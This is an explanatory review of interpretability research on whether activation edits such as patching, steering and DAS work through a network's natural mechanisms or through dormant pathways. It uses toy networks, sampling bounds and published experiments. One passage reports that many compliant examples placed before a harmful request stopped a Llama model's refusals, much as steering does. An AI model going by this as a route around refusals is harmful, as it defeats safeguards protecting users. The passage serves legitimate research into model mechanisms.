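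Grant and colleagues generalize from this example. They say an edit from class B to class A activates a hidden pathway if some unit is silent on every natural class-A activation but fires on an edited class-B activation. This condition is looser than their definition of a hidden pathway, which requires the unit to be silent on all natural activations. A unit that normally fires on class B would meet the condition if the edit failed to switch it off, even though natural inputs regularly activate it. Unit 3 meets the stricter definition because it is silent on natural activations from both classes.

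### Moving the edited state back

To confirm that unit 3 caused the flip, Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited activation onto the convex hull of the class-A activations. This replaces the edited activation with the nearest weighted average of class-A activations. If the answer returns to class B, they conclude that the flip depended on unnatural activity and not on a genuine mechanism.

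There are only two class-A activations, so their hull is the line segment between (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Both edited states project to its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). At this point, units 1 and 2 are exactly at their thresholds, so they output zero. Unit 3 also outputs zero. The total is zero, and the answer is class B, as the check predicts.

But the network does not put the midpoint in class A, even though it is the average of the two class-A activations. Every other point on the line scores above zero, because unit 1 fires on the half nearer A1 and unit 2 fires on the half nearer A2. The projection removes the unnatural activity, but it also moves the activation to the only point on the line where both natural units are off. The edited B2 also fails the check, even though it changed class through a natural unit.

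The check is more informative when the edit still works after projection. A unit's weighted sum at an average of several activations is the average of its sums at those activations. If the sum is never positive on natural class-A activations, it can't be positive anywhere in their hull, so projection always silences a unit like unit 3. An effect that survives projection therefore does not depend on such units. This guarantee covers only units that receive the edited activation directly. It also requires projecting onto the hull, and may fail with the local flat surface that Grant and colleagues offer as an alternative, because that surface can extend beyond the natural points.

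In a trained model too, a point between two natural activations may not itself be natural. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports steering experiments on a language model whose activations lie along a curve for distributions with means from 300 to 700. Moving an activation in a straight line from one group's average to another's took the model's predictions far from the intended family of distributions, while following the curve kept them much closer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) applies the same approach to four tasks, fitting a curved surface to the natural activations and moving edited states along it. This method depends on how well the surface fits, but it does not require every average of natural states to be natural.

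Grant and colleagues also propose an algorithm that takes the part of an edit that projection removes, adds it to a range of natural activations, and measures the largest change in the output. If the change is below a chosen tolerance, the algorithm labels the divergence harmless. In the four-number example, the removed part of B1 is (0, 0, 0, −0.5), which changes the total by up to 0.5. The removed part of B2 is (0, 0, 0, 0.5), which changes the total by up to 0.25. A tolerance between these values would label only B2's divergence harmless, but the method gives no reason to choose one in that range, and with any lower tolerance neither would be labeled harmless. The algorithm also gave inconsistent results when Liu and Chen tried it on language models with planted pathways.

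A list of newly active units can also miss a false mechanism. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, the output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ equals h₂ on every natural input, so the two cancel and only h₃ and h₄ affect the answer. The base activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the source activation (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. If a researcher patches only h₂, the activation becomes (1, 3, 1, 1) and y becomes −1, exactly as it is for the source. The experiment seems to confirm that the network decides by h₂, when on natural inputs h₂ never makes a difference. Each number in the patched activation occurs naturally, and no silent unit has switched on. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

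### A change that waits for another context

An edit can appear to have done nothing wrong and still alter what the network does in other circumstances. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. To illustrate it, they add a third class, C, and a context value v, which represents information from elsewhere. The network now picks the class with the highest of three scores:

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

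B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + v − 1

For the edited B1, where only unit 3 is active, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores v − 0.5. The network breaks ties in favour of A, so the answer is A when v is zero, and the edit seems to have done what the researcher wanted. Once v passes 0.75, C scores highest and the answer changes to C.

No unedited state switches to C at so low a value of v. Unit 3 is silent in all of them, so C's score is v − 1, and the highest competing score is at least 0.25. A1, B1 and B2 switch to C when v passes 1.25, and A2 switches when v passes 1.5. Grant and colleagues give a limit of 1 for natural inputs, but C's score only becomes positive there and still has to exceed the other classes' scores. The edit therefore causes an answer of C for v between 0.75 and 1.25, a range twice as wide as the one they report. The edited B2 still switches at 1.25, because its units match those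 of A1.

To rule out a dormant change, a researcher would have to test the edit in every possible context, which is impractical. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any newly active units, projecting edited states back towards natural ones, and checking whether the output flips as irrelevant parts of the context vary.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a paper on merged models, follows similar advice. It reports how far its intervention moves the activations and repeats it at five depths and on three sets of prompts. The direction of the effect depended on the angle of the edit, not its size. Beyond a set strength, the paper interprets only the order of the effects, not their exact sizes. These tests make it less likely that the result is specific to one context, but it could still differ in contexts that weren't tested.

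### Measuring divergence in real models

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move activations in language models. For mean-difference patching, they repeated an experiment on how a model links entities to their attributes, using Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They examined 100 contexts at four token positions in every layer.

The second method was the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat these directions as candidate concepts and often put the rewritten activation back into the model. Grant and colleagues compared 2,000 rewritten activations from layer 25 of the same Llama model with the originals. For DAS, they took 1,000 patched activations from an existing experiment in which a language model judges prices.

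The researchers compared the edited and natural activations by earth mover's distance. If each set is a cloud of points, this is the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must travel to form the other. Two natural samples also differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers used the distance between natural sets as a baseline. For all three methods, the distance between edited and natural activations exceeded this baseline.

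This shows that the edits changed the distribution, but not that they activated a hidden pathway. Distance does not measure direction, so a short move across a threshold can change the model's answer even though a long move within the behavioural null-space does not affect it. For mean-difference patching, Grant and colleagues plotted layer 10 because it had the smallest distance, but they note that this measure did not necessarily match how divergent the plotted clouds looked.

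Some researchers defend their edits with simpler distance checks. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares edited activations in the model Gemma 3 with unedited ones, using the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths. Steering, patching and added noise all kept the cosine of the angle above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Between pairs of natural activations, the cosine was mostly between 0.997 and 1. This is useful evidence against large disruption, but a cosine of 0.997 still allows a sideways shift of about 8% of the activation's length, which could switch on a silent unit if it were in the wrong direction.

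*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a patched activation if it lies more than two units from the natural average, on a scale that allows for natural variation. It then labels the divergence pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect, and harmless otherwise.

The rule has three weaknesses. Natural activations with many dimensions also lie far from their average. With 100 dimensions and a bell-shaped distribution, a typical natural point is at a distance of about 10 on this scale, so a limit of two would flag almost everything. A large effect from an unusual activation may still come through a unit that natural inputs activate, as the edited B2 shows. The 10% threshold is also the same whatever the researcher is trying to claim.

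### Training edits to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by changing how DAS is trained. To its usual reward for the right answer they added a second term, the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which rewards the edit for producing an activation like those the model has when it reaches that answer naturally. For each edit, they collect natural activations that have the intended values of the variables under study and average them. The loss is smaller the closer the edited activation is to this average, in both distance and direction:

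total loss = DAS loss + ε × CL loss

where ε sets how much closeness counts. In their version, only the dimensions that DAS has assigned to the variables count towards closeness, and the rest of the activation is free to diverge.

The first test of the CL loss used artificial activations with ten classes arranged in a grid. Along the two dimensions that define the classes, the earth mover's distance was 0.043 after training with DAS alone and 0.024 after training with the CL loss alone. The edits produced the intended class about as often with the CL loss (97.7%) as with DAS (98.1%). The CL loss also helped when an edit was trained on four of the classes and tested on four others. In a regression over 30 training runs, the remaining divergence explained about 73% of the variation in accuracy, but the regression's errors were heavily skewed, so a few unusual runs may account for much of the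 relationship.

Adding the CL loss to the language-model experiment on prices also reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. The existing data contained few natural activations with the right values, so Grant and colleagues had to generate a text to supply one for each edit. This is feasible when researchers know exactly which variables the edit should change, but harder when they are still trying to find out what an activation represents.

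Both Grant and colleagues and Liu and Chen point out that the loss reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike. Averaging activations to get the loss's target can also create the problem that weakened the projection check. In the four-number network, averaging all the class-A activations would give a target of (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network assigns to class B. An earlier version of the loss avoids this by using a single natural activation as its target, but the target then depends on which activation the researcher picks.

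### What hand-built networks leave open

The four-number network has only four natural activations, so four calculations are enough to show that unit 3 is silent. We have no complete list of natural activations for a language model, so we can't check every case this way.

Grant and colleagues also chose the weights by hand so that unit 3 would be silent on natural inputs but determine the output after the edit. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had earlier built a network with three units to make a similar point. Such examples prove that an edit can produce the right answer through the wrong mechanism, but they don't show how often training creates the necessary weights. The measurements on language models don't show this either, because they record how far edits moved the activations, not which units then produced the answer. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to classify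 divergence as pernicious, so they could not count how often pernicious divergence occurs in trained models.

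## Searching ordinary inputs for the same internal state

A researcher who suspects that an edit has switched on a dormant unit can check whether any input activates that unit in the unedited model. They can run the model on a large sample of text and record when the unit activates, or search for a prompt that activates it. A single such input refutes the claim that no input activates the unit, but failing to find one is weaker evidence, whose strength depends on the size of the sample or the quality of the search.

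### What a silent sample rules out

Suppose a unit fires on a fraction p of all inputs. The probability that it stays silent on n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. A unit that never fires on one million samples could therefore fire on about 3 inputs in a million. At that rate, it would fire about 30 million times in a training corpus of ten trillion tokens.

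This limit applies to one unit chosen in advance. If 10,000 units each had a true firing rate of 3 in a million inputs, about 500 of them would never fire in the sample. To be 95% confident about all 10,000 together, a researcher would have to raise the limit to about 12/n.

The calculation also assumes independent samples, but tokens from the same document are not independent. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that detects French, which can be active across a whole paragraph. If the million tokens come from 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, a unit that fires throughout French documents had only 1,000 chances to appear, so the limit is 3 in 1,000 documents. The ten-trillion-token corpus would contain ten billion documents of this length, and the unit could fire throughout 30 million of them, or on 30 billion tokens. Taking one token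 from each of a million randomly chosen documents would avoid the problem, but the model would have to process far more text.

### Neurons and attention heads that are usually off

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded which neurons fired in Meta's OPT models on more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, legal documents and code. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons never fired. Voita and colleagues left open whether these neurons can't fire at all or whether they respond to something too rare to appear in that text.

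There is some reason to suspect that the silent neurons respond only to rare inputs. They were all in the first half of the network, where many of the active neurons respond to only a few tokens, such as the variants of "weather". A neuron that responded only to a very rare word would look dead in any sample without that word.

More recent work also calls units dead after limited samples. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) counts a neuron as dead if it does not activate during one training step of just over a million tokens. More than 30% of neurons met this standard at the recommended setting of the activation penalty. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens, because rare features often appear dead in a single batch.

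A unit that is off on most tokens may still be in regular use. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that in Nemotron-H-8B, a model whose neurons can output exact zeros, about 93% of these outputs are zero on average, and at least 91% are zero in each of 256 batches. The share would be just as steady if every neuron fired on a random 7% of tokens, so it doesn't show that the same neurons are always off. In a test of factual knowledge, *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that fewer than 10% of inactive neurons stayed inactive across all the examples.

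*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) points out that neurons in most current models rarely output exactly zero. "Inactive" therefore has to mean "below some threshold". For testing an edit, a sensible threshold is the activation level the edit produces in the unit. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound on how often natural text drives the unit that high.

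Attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each attention layer, can also be inactive. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so it can't set them all to zero. But it can bring its output close to zero by putting nearly all its weight on a token that contributes almost nothing, usually the first one. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single head had to suppress its output on some inputs but not others. Training produced a sink in every run tested.

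*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) identifies a head in a language model that is dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on code from GitHub. A researcher who sampled only Wikipedia could conclude that the model never uses that head.

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 models and found that, on average, they could set more than 12% of heads to zero while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. They chose the heads anew for each input, so a head removed for one input may be needed for another. The count also depends on how inactivity is defined. They usually found the largest number of removable heads by looking for small outputs, and would have found fewer than 5% by looking for heads that attend mainly to the first token.

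*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing any one of the heads that attend most strongly to the start token has little effect on MMLU accuracy in three recent models. MMLU contains only exam questions, so some of these heads could still matter for code.

### Searching for a prompt that activates a chosen unit

A search can find triggers that a sample would miss. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, start with 12 random tokens and use the network's gradients to estimate which replacements would make a chosen neuron more active. They try a batch of replacements, keep the best prompts and repeat 300 times. They also penalize improbable text at eight different strengths, which produces prompts ranging from readable to garbled.

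One neuron in Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." The search showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and even more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example". Thompson and colleagues' prompts consistently produced higher activity than the strongest examples from a dataset.

Their results also show why a failed search proves little. In 60 runs on this neuron from different starting points, the highest activity found in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 when they counted only fairly natural prompts. Some runs found no natural-looking trigger, although others found strong ones. A researcher could estimate how strongly a failed search counts as evidence that no trigger exists by running the same search on units with known but rare triggers and counting how many it finds.

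When a neuron with a hard threshold is at zero, small changes to the prompt don't affect its output, so there is no gradient to follow. The search has to target the weighted sum before the threshold instead.

Replacing one token at a time can also fail when several words must change together, so Graham and colleagues have a language model propose larger rewrites during the search. Their benchmark includes 205 sparse-autoencoder features that a method must activate with fluent text. They conclude that existing methods still lack the fluency and control needed for practical safety work. Fluency matters because a garbled prompt that activates a unit shows only that some prompt can activate it, not that ordinary text would.

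### Why no prompt exactly matches a steered state

Searching for a prompt that exactly reproduces an entire steered activation is almost surely futile, according to the April 2026 theorem by Mishra and colleagues. Their proof considers two prompts at a time. Let s be a prompt that the researcher steers and s′ a prompt left unsteered, and let Θ stand for all the model's weights. The squared distance between the two resulting activations is

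g(Θ) = ‖h(s′; Θ) − h_steered(s; Θ)‖²

which is zero only if they match exactly.

If the neurons use smooth functions such as GELU, each activation is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. The usual steering vector is a difference between averages of the model's activations, so it and g are also real-analytic. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² − y is zero only along a curve, which has no area.

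Finding one setting of the weights for which g is above zero is enough to rule out the first possibility, and Mishra and colleagues construct such settings. In the simplest case, they switch off nearly all the weights so that the network only passes on a code for each token's position, and they choose codes that the steering vector can't make equal.

Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of making this pair of prompts match. There are only countably many pairs (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), and countably many events of probability zero have a combined probability of zero, so the probability that any pair matches is also zero. Mishra and colleagues extend the result to trained models using a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that covers any finite number of ordinary training steps. They also consider a vector designed to make the two activations match at one token.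 The activations then almost surely differ again at the next token.

### Attempts to find a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three chat models with half a billion to one billion weights. They used SipIt, an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations. It tries the tokens in the vocabulary at the first position until one produces the recorded activation, then fixes that token and moves to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unedited activations in all three models, but it failed at the first token every time when given steered activations.

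Failing to find a match at the first token is not very informative. The model has processed only one token by then, so it has no more natural states than there are tokens in its vocabulary. Almost any edit would produce a state that matches none of them.

When Mishra and colleagues had the algorithm accept the nearest token at each position, it usually rebuilt the original prompt, and the model gave its unsteered answer. They take this as a sign that steering shifts activations in ways that another prompt can't reproduce. It also shows that the distance between internal states doesn't reliably predict behaviour, because the nearest natural states they found led to a different answer from the steered ones.

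SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so the researchers also tried longer prompts. They placed 1 to 64 examples of similar requests with compliant answers before a request that the model would normally refuse. In the sample they show, the small Llama model still refused with up to 16 examples but stopped refusing with 32 or 64, much as it does under steering. However, its activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as examples were added. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the distance grew only slightly.

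Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the steering vector overcome refusal by different mechanisms. They may be right, but the distances are weak evidence, because a long series of examples also changes how the model represents the topic, the format and the position in the text. The total distance includes all these changes, even those in the behavioural null-space. Repeating the test with 64 harmless examples would show how much of the distance comes from the extra text alone. A more direct test would measure only the part of the activation that affects whether the model refuses.

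### How close a prompt needs to come

The theorem covers only exact matches, so it applies even to negligible edits. If a researcher adds a random vector a billionth as long as the activation, the same proof shows that the result is almost surely a state that no prompt produces, yet nobody would expect so small a change to activate a dormant pathway. In Grant and colleagues' four-number network, the edited B2 matched no natural activation either, but it produced the same outputs from all three units as the natural input A1. Showing that no input produces exactly the edited state therefore does not establish whether the edit uses the normal mechanism or bypasses it.

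Prompts are countable, but they could still produce states arbitrarily close to a steered state. Fractions are countable too, and a random point on the number line is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. There are finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, so the states they produce must leave gaps, but the theorem does not establish how large the gaps are.

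The more of an activation a prompt has to match, the harder it is to get close. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. An activation of 2,048 numbers has about 10⁶¹⁶ possible patterns of plus and minus signs, so prompts of this length can produce only a tiny fraction of them. But to switch on a single neuron, a prompt only has to raise one weighted sum above a threshold.

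A bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich provides some early evidence on how close a prompt's activations need to come to steered ones. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, added a vector for answering in German at the fixed tokens between a user's request and the model's answer, and recorded the resulting activations. Akar then searched for 20 tokens that, when appended to the request, would bring the unsteered activations as close as possible to the recorded ones. The distance fell, then levelled off above zero. With the added tokens, four small models answered 87% to 100% of 30 English prompts in German. For Gemma-2-2B, the figure was 87%, compared with 90% for steering at the same positions.

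Reproducing this behaviour therefore doesn't require an exact match. The steered activations also seem to have been a useful target, since a search that aimed directly for the opening words of a German answer succeeded on only 37% of prompts in Gemma-2-2B. However, chat models answer in German when a user asks them to. The added tokens may have triggered this normal response, while steering worked through a different pathway.

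Akar's other results suggest that closeness to the target internal state does not always predict behaviour. In a search for one set of added tokens to suit many prompts, the success rate rose when a larger language model rewrote the tokens halfway through, but the final distance hardly changed. Refusal was harder to reproduce than German, and a close match did not guarantee the intended behaviour.

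An edit can also have exactly the same effect as a prompt on one part of the network without reproducing any natural activation. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves this for a single attention head. For each earlier token, the head computes a key, which determines how much attention the token gets, and a value, which is what the token contributes. Adding a word to the prompt gives the head one more key and value. Under certain conditions, a researcher can instead shift an existing token's activation so that its new key and value have the same effect on the head as the original token and the added word combined.

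The head then produces the same output in both cases, even if no prompt produces the shifted activation. This is compatible with Mishra and colleagues' theorem, which compares whole activations. But Zhu and Zhu hold the rest of the context fixed and do not show that the match extends to the full model, where other components also read the shifted activation and may respond differently.

Similar activations can also arise in different ways. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures how closely several steering methods reproduce the activations that a prompt causes in three models. Different sets of steering vectors can come close to the prompted activations, and the vector at a given layer may not reflect what the prompt does there.

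### Prompting and steering as shifts in one belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, emphasise what prompting and steering have in common. They treat a model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as the idea that it should answer as a narcissist would. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, while steering changes its prior, the belief the model starts with. If m is the steering strength and N the number of examples, then

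log-odds of the concept = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where b reflects the starting belief, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. The exponent makes each new example count for less than the one before when α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to have a 50% chance of adopting the persona, because √36 = 6. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, 16 examples are enough. A modest change in steering can thus make behaviour change suddenly when the prompt has already brought the model close to the tipping point.

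Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas and up to 128 examples. The model answered yes or no when asked whether it would say a given statement. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the behaviour at others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. They could also predict how many examples it would take for the persona to become the more likely choice.

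The formula describes average behaviour better than individual answers, and it works only for moderate steering. Beyond a certain strength, the probability of the persona's answer no longer rises steadily. Bigelow and colleagues attribute this to very strong steering pushing activations outside the region where the belief is defined.

Mishra and colleagues call the belief account a useful abstraction but deny that steering and examples are mechanistically equivalent. The good fit does not settle whether they are equivalent, because it concerns only the model's outputs. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" is a logit difference, to which the model's components contribute largely additively. If examples raised the log-odds through the usual pathway and steering raised it through a dormant one, their effects could still add up roughly as the formula predicts.

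To compare the mechanisms, a researcher would have to find the units through which steering changes the answer and record their activity on prompts with many examples. The researcher would then steer the model while holding those units within the recorded range, much as Liu and Chen did in Qwen. If steering still worked, its effect would not depend on driving those units to levels that prompts never produce.

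## Patching part of an activation in real language models

In November 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that patching only part of an activation can activate a dormant pathway in a real language model. They built a three-unit example, reported what looked like the same effect in two sizes of GPT-2, and called it an interpretability illusion. Within two months, several of DAS's developers replied that the effect was not an illusion.

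### A network with one idle unit

The example network takes a number x, computes three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so it always returns x. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first also follows the input, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected. The second is dormant. It is always zero, but the output would change if something changed it.

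Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5:

| Patched part | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row uses the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (4/√2)·v = (2, 2, 0) to the hidden values. The output is then 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, the same as patching the true unit, although the third unit still holds 1. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit and adds part of it to the dormant unit, which changes the output.

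An MLP layer has plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix maps their activity to the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on later computation. They form the matrix's null-space, and the dimensions orthogonal to them form its row space. Neuron activity depends on the residual stream, so some direction in the null-space probably tracks any given feature. The matrix's output can also point in any direction of the residual stream, so some pattern of neuron activity would give later layers the signal they respond to, even if the layer never produces that pattern.

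To test for an illusion, Makelov and colleagues split a learned direction into its null-space and row-space parts and patch each separately. They suspect one if the effect disappears without the null-space part, which can't affect the output by itself.

### The order of two names

If a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small continues it with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how the model does it. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to find the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes little to the task.

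Makelov and colleagues trained two DAS directions, one in that MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8, to make the model behave as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's logit difference in favour of the right name. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name. The test sentences used names, objects and templates that were not in the training set.

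| Patched part | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of that effect depended on the null-space part. The row-space part was only roughly dormant, since it varied a little with the order of the names. The team also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the existence of such a direction is poor evidence that the layer learned anything about names.

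The residual-stream direction is their example of a successful search. Every part of the residual stream is connected to some later component, so for this test they used the part that Wang's name-finding heads do not read. Removing that part from the learned direction hardly weakened the patch. They also calculated, without DAS, the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. Its cosine with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The heads that Wang had identified in layers 7 and 8 write to the learned direction, as expected if it carries the signal.

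Another reason to trust patching the residual stream more is that everything earlier layers contribute at the final position passes through it, so no signal there can bypass the patch. When the MLP is patched instead, the original signal continues along the residual stream and the patch adds a second one. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS at bottlenecks like the residual stream and checking the result with evidence other than the model's answer.

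### Facts and weight edits

The second experiment used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching along it would replace one fact's answer with the other's. For example, patching from "The Colosseum is in" would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". These directions changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the null-space part of each direction. As in the first experiment, patching the whole MLP layer had almost no effect.

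This bears on a puzzle about ROME, a method for changing a fact permanently by editing a model's weights. ROME adds a rank-one matrix, built from two vectors a and b, to an MLP's output matrix W. For neuron activity x, the layer then outputs

Wx + (b·x)a

The edit adds a fixed vector a, in proportion to how well x matches b. Patching a direction v similarly adds a multiple of the fixed vector Wv. Makelov and colleagues proved that each of their patches has a corresponding rank-one edit with the same effect on the MLP's output at the patched token. The model's predictions were almost the same with either. Conversely, they closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 with an intervention along one direction. This intervention almost never produced the new answer once they removed the null-space part of that direction.

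Peter Hase and colleagues found that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that do not seem to store it. The link to patching could explain this, because the edit can create a new pathway from the subject to the answer without overwriting a stored fact. This is fine if the goal is to change the model, but the edit's success doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

### The case against calling it an illusion

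Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that these effects occur but regard them as discoveries about how networks represent information. Their best argument begins with the three-unit network. If we describe its activations using v, the direction at right angles to v in the same plane, and the third unit, then the network computes

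y = x − x + x

The first x is the contribution along v, the second cancels it, and the third comes from unit 3. Patching 5 into the first term gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, and patching it into the third gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. In this description, the network copies its input in two ways, one of which is v. Calling v illusory depends on treating the three original units as the natural ones. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in their small example.

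The argument also applies to features spread across many neurons. When an input changes, the activity of those neurons changes too, and part of that change can lie in the null-space. A direction that follows the model's natural variation will therefore usually have a null-space part. Wu and colleagues conclude that the geometry makes such a part expected, and that a test that counts it against an explanation can reject a correct one.

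Wu and colleagues illustrate this with unit 3, which both sides accept as genuine. Its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along it gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5. That result depends on leaving the vector at its original length of about 0.45, but patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. When the vector is rescaled to length one, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Rescaling therefore removes the mismatch, which Wu and colleagues expected it to make worse.

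Even with the correction, the diagnostic cannot distinguish the disputed direction v from unit 3 in this network. There is only one output, so the row space has one dimension, and v and unit 3 have the same row-space part after rescaling. Both give 5. Without rescaling, v gives 2.6 and looks more genuine than the true unit. The diagnostic can be more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where the row space has 768 dimensions, but even there a null-space part alone does not prove an error.

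Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They interpret a direction that flips 4.2% of answers as a failed search. In their own rerun, DAS flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The logit measure can also exaggerate an intervention's effect. If a model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. In the factual recall experiments, they object that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair. It could have learned simply to produce one answer, which reveals little about how the model recalls facts. If better examples were found, Wu and colleagues would see them as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

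Makelov and colleagues answer several of these points in the full version of the original paper. Several components contribute to the names task, so one that removes nearly half of the preference matters, and three of them together would reliably change the answer. They also concede that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel. They find this unlikely because a direction with the same effect exists in an MLP with random weights. They also expect such a direction in every MLP layer between two components that communicate, and it would be surprising if all of those layers contained real signals that cancel almost exactly. They add that redrawing the axes is harder to justify in a real model, because making the disputed direction look like a natural unit would require mixing MLP neurons with the residual stream, even though different components seem to do different jobs.

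These arguments favour the dormant reading for GPT-2 but don't prove it. The random-weight result shows that such a direction can exist without learning, but it doesn't rule out that the trained layer's signals sometimes cancel. The two sides also came closer to agreeing. Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, became an author of the version published at ICLR 2024. In that version, Makelov and colleagues still use the word "illusion", but they say the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset, much as the reply had suspected in the experiment on facts.

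### Searches that supply the computation themselves

A more flexible search can create even more of the structure it appears to find. DAS rotates an activation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can bend the space as well as rotate it. The paper calls this step the alignment map because it matches parts of the activation to the variables of a proposed algorithm.

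They proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that leads to it. The map can then work like a lookup table, identifying the inputs from their activations and choosing a new activation that gives the required output.

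In experiments on the names task, flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the match can't reveal a mechanism they use for the task. The maps worked on new sentences but failed when the test names differed from the training names. The strength of a held-out test therefore depends on how much its examples differ from the training set.

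Restricting the map to a rotation helps. As a Pythia model with 410 million weights was trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, whereas the most flexible map was nearly 100% accurate from the start. But Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a rotation may contribute something the model does not do on its own.

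### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

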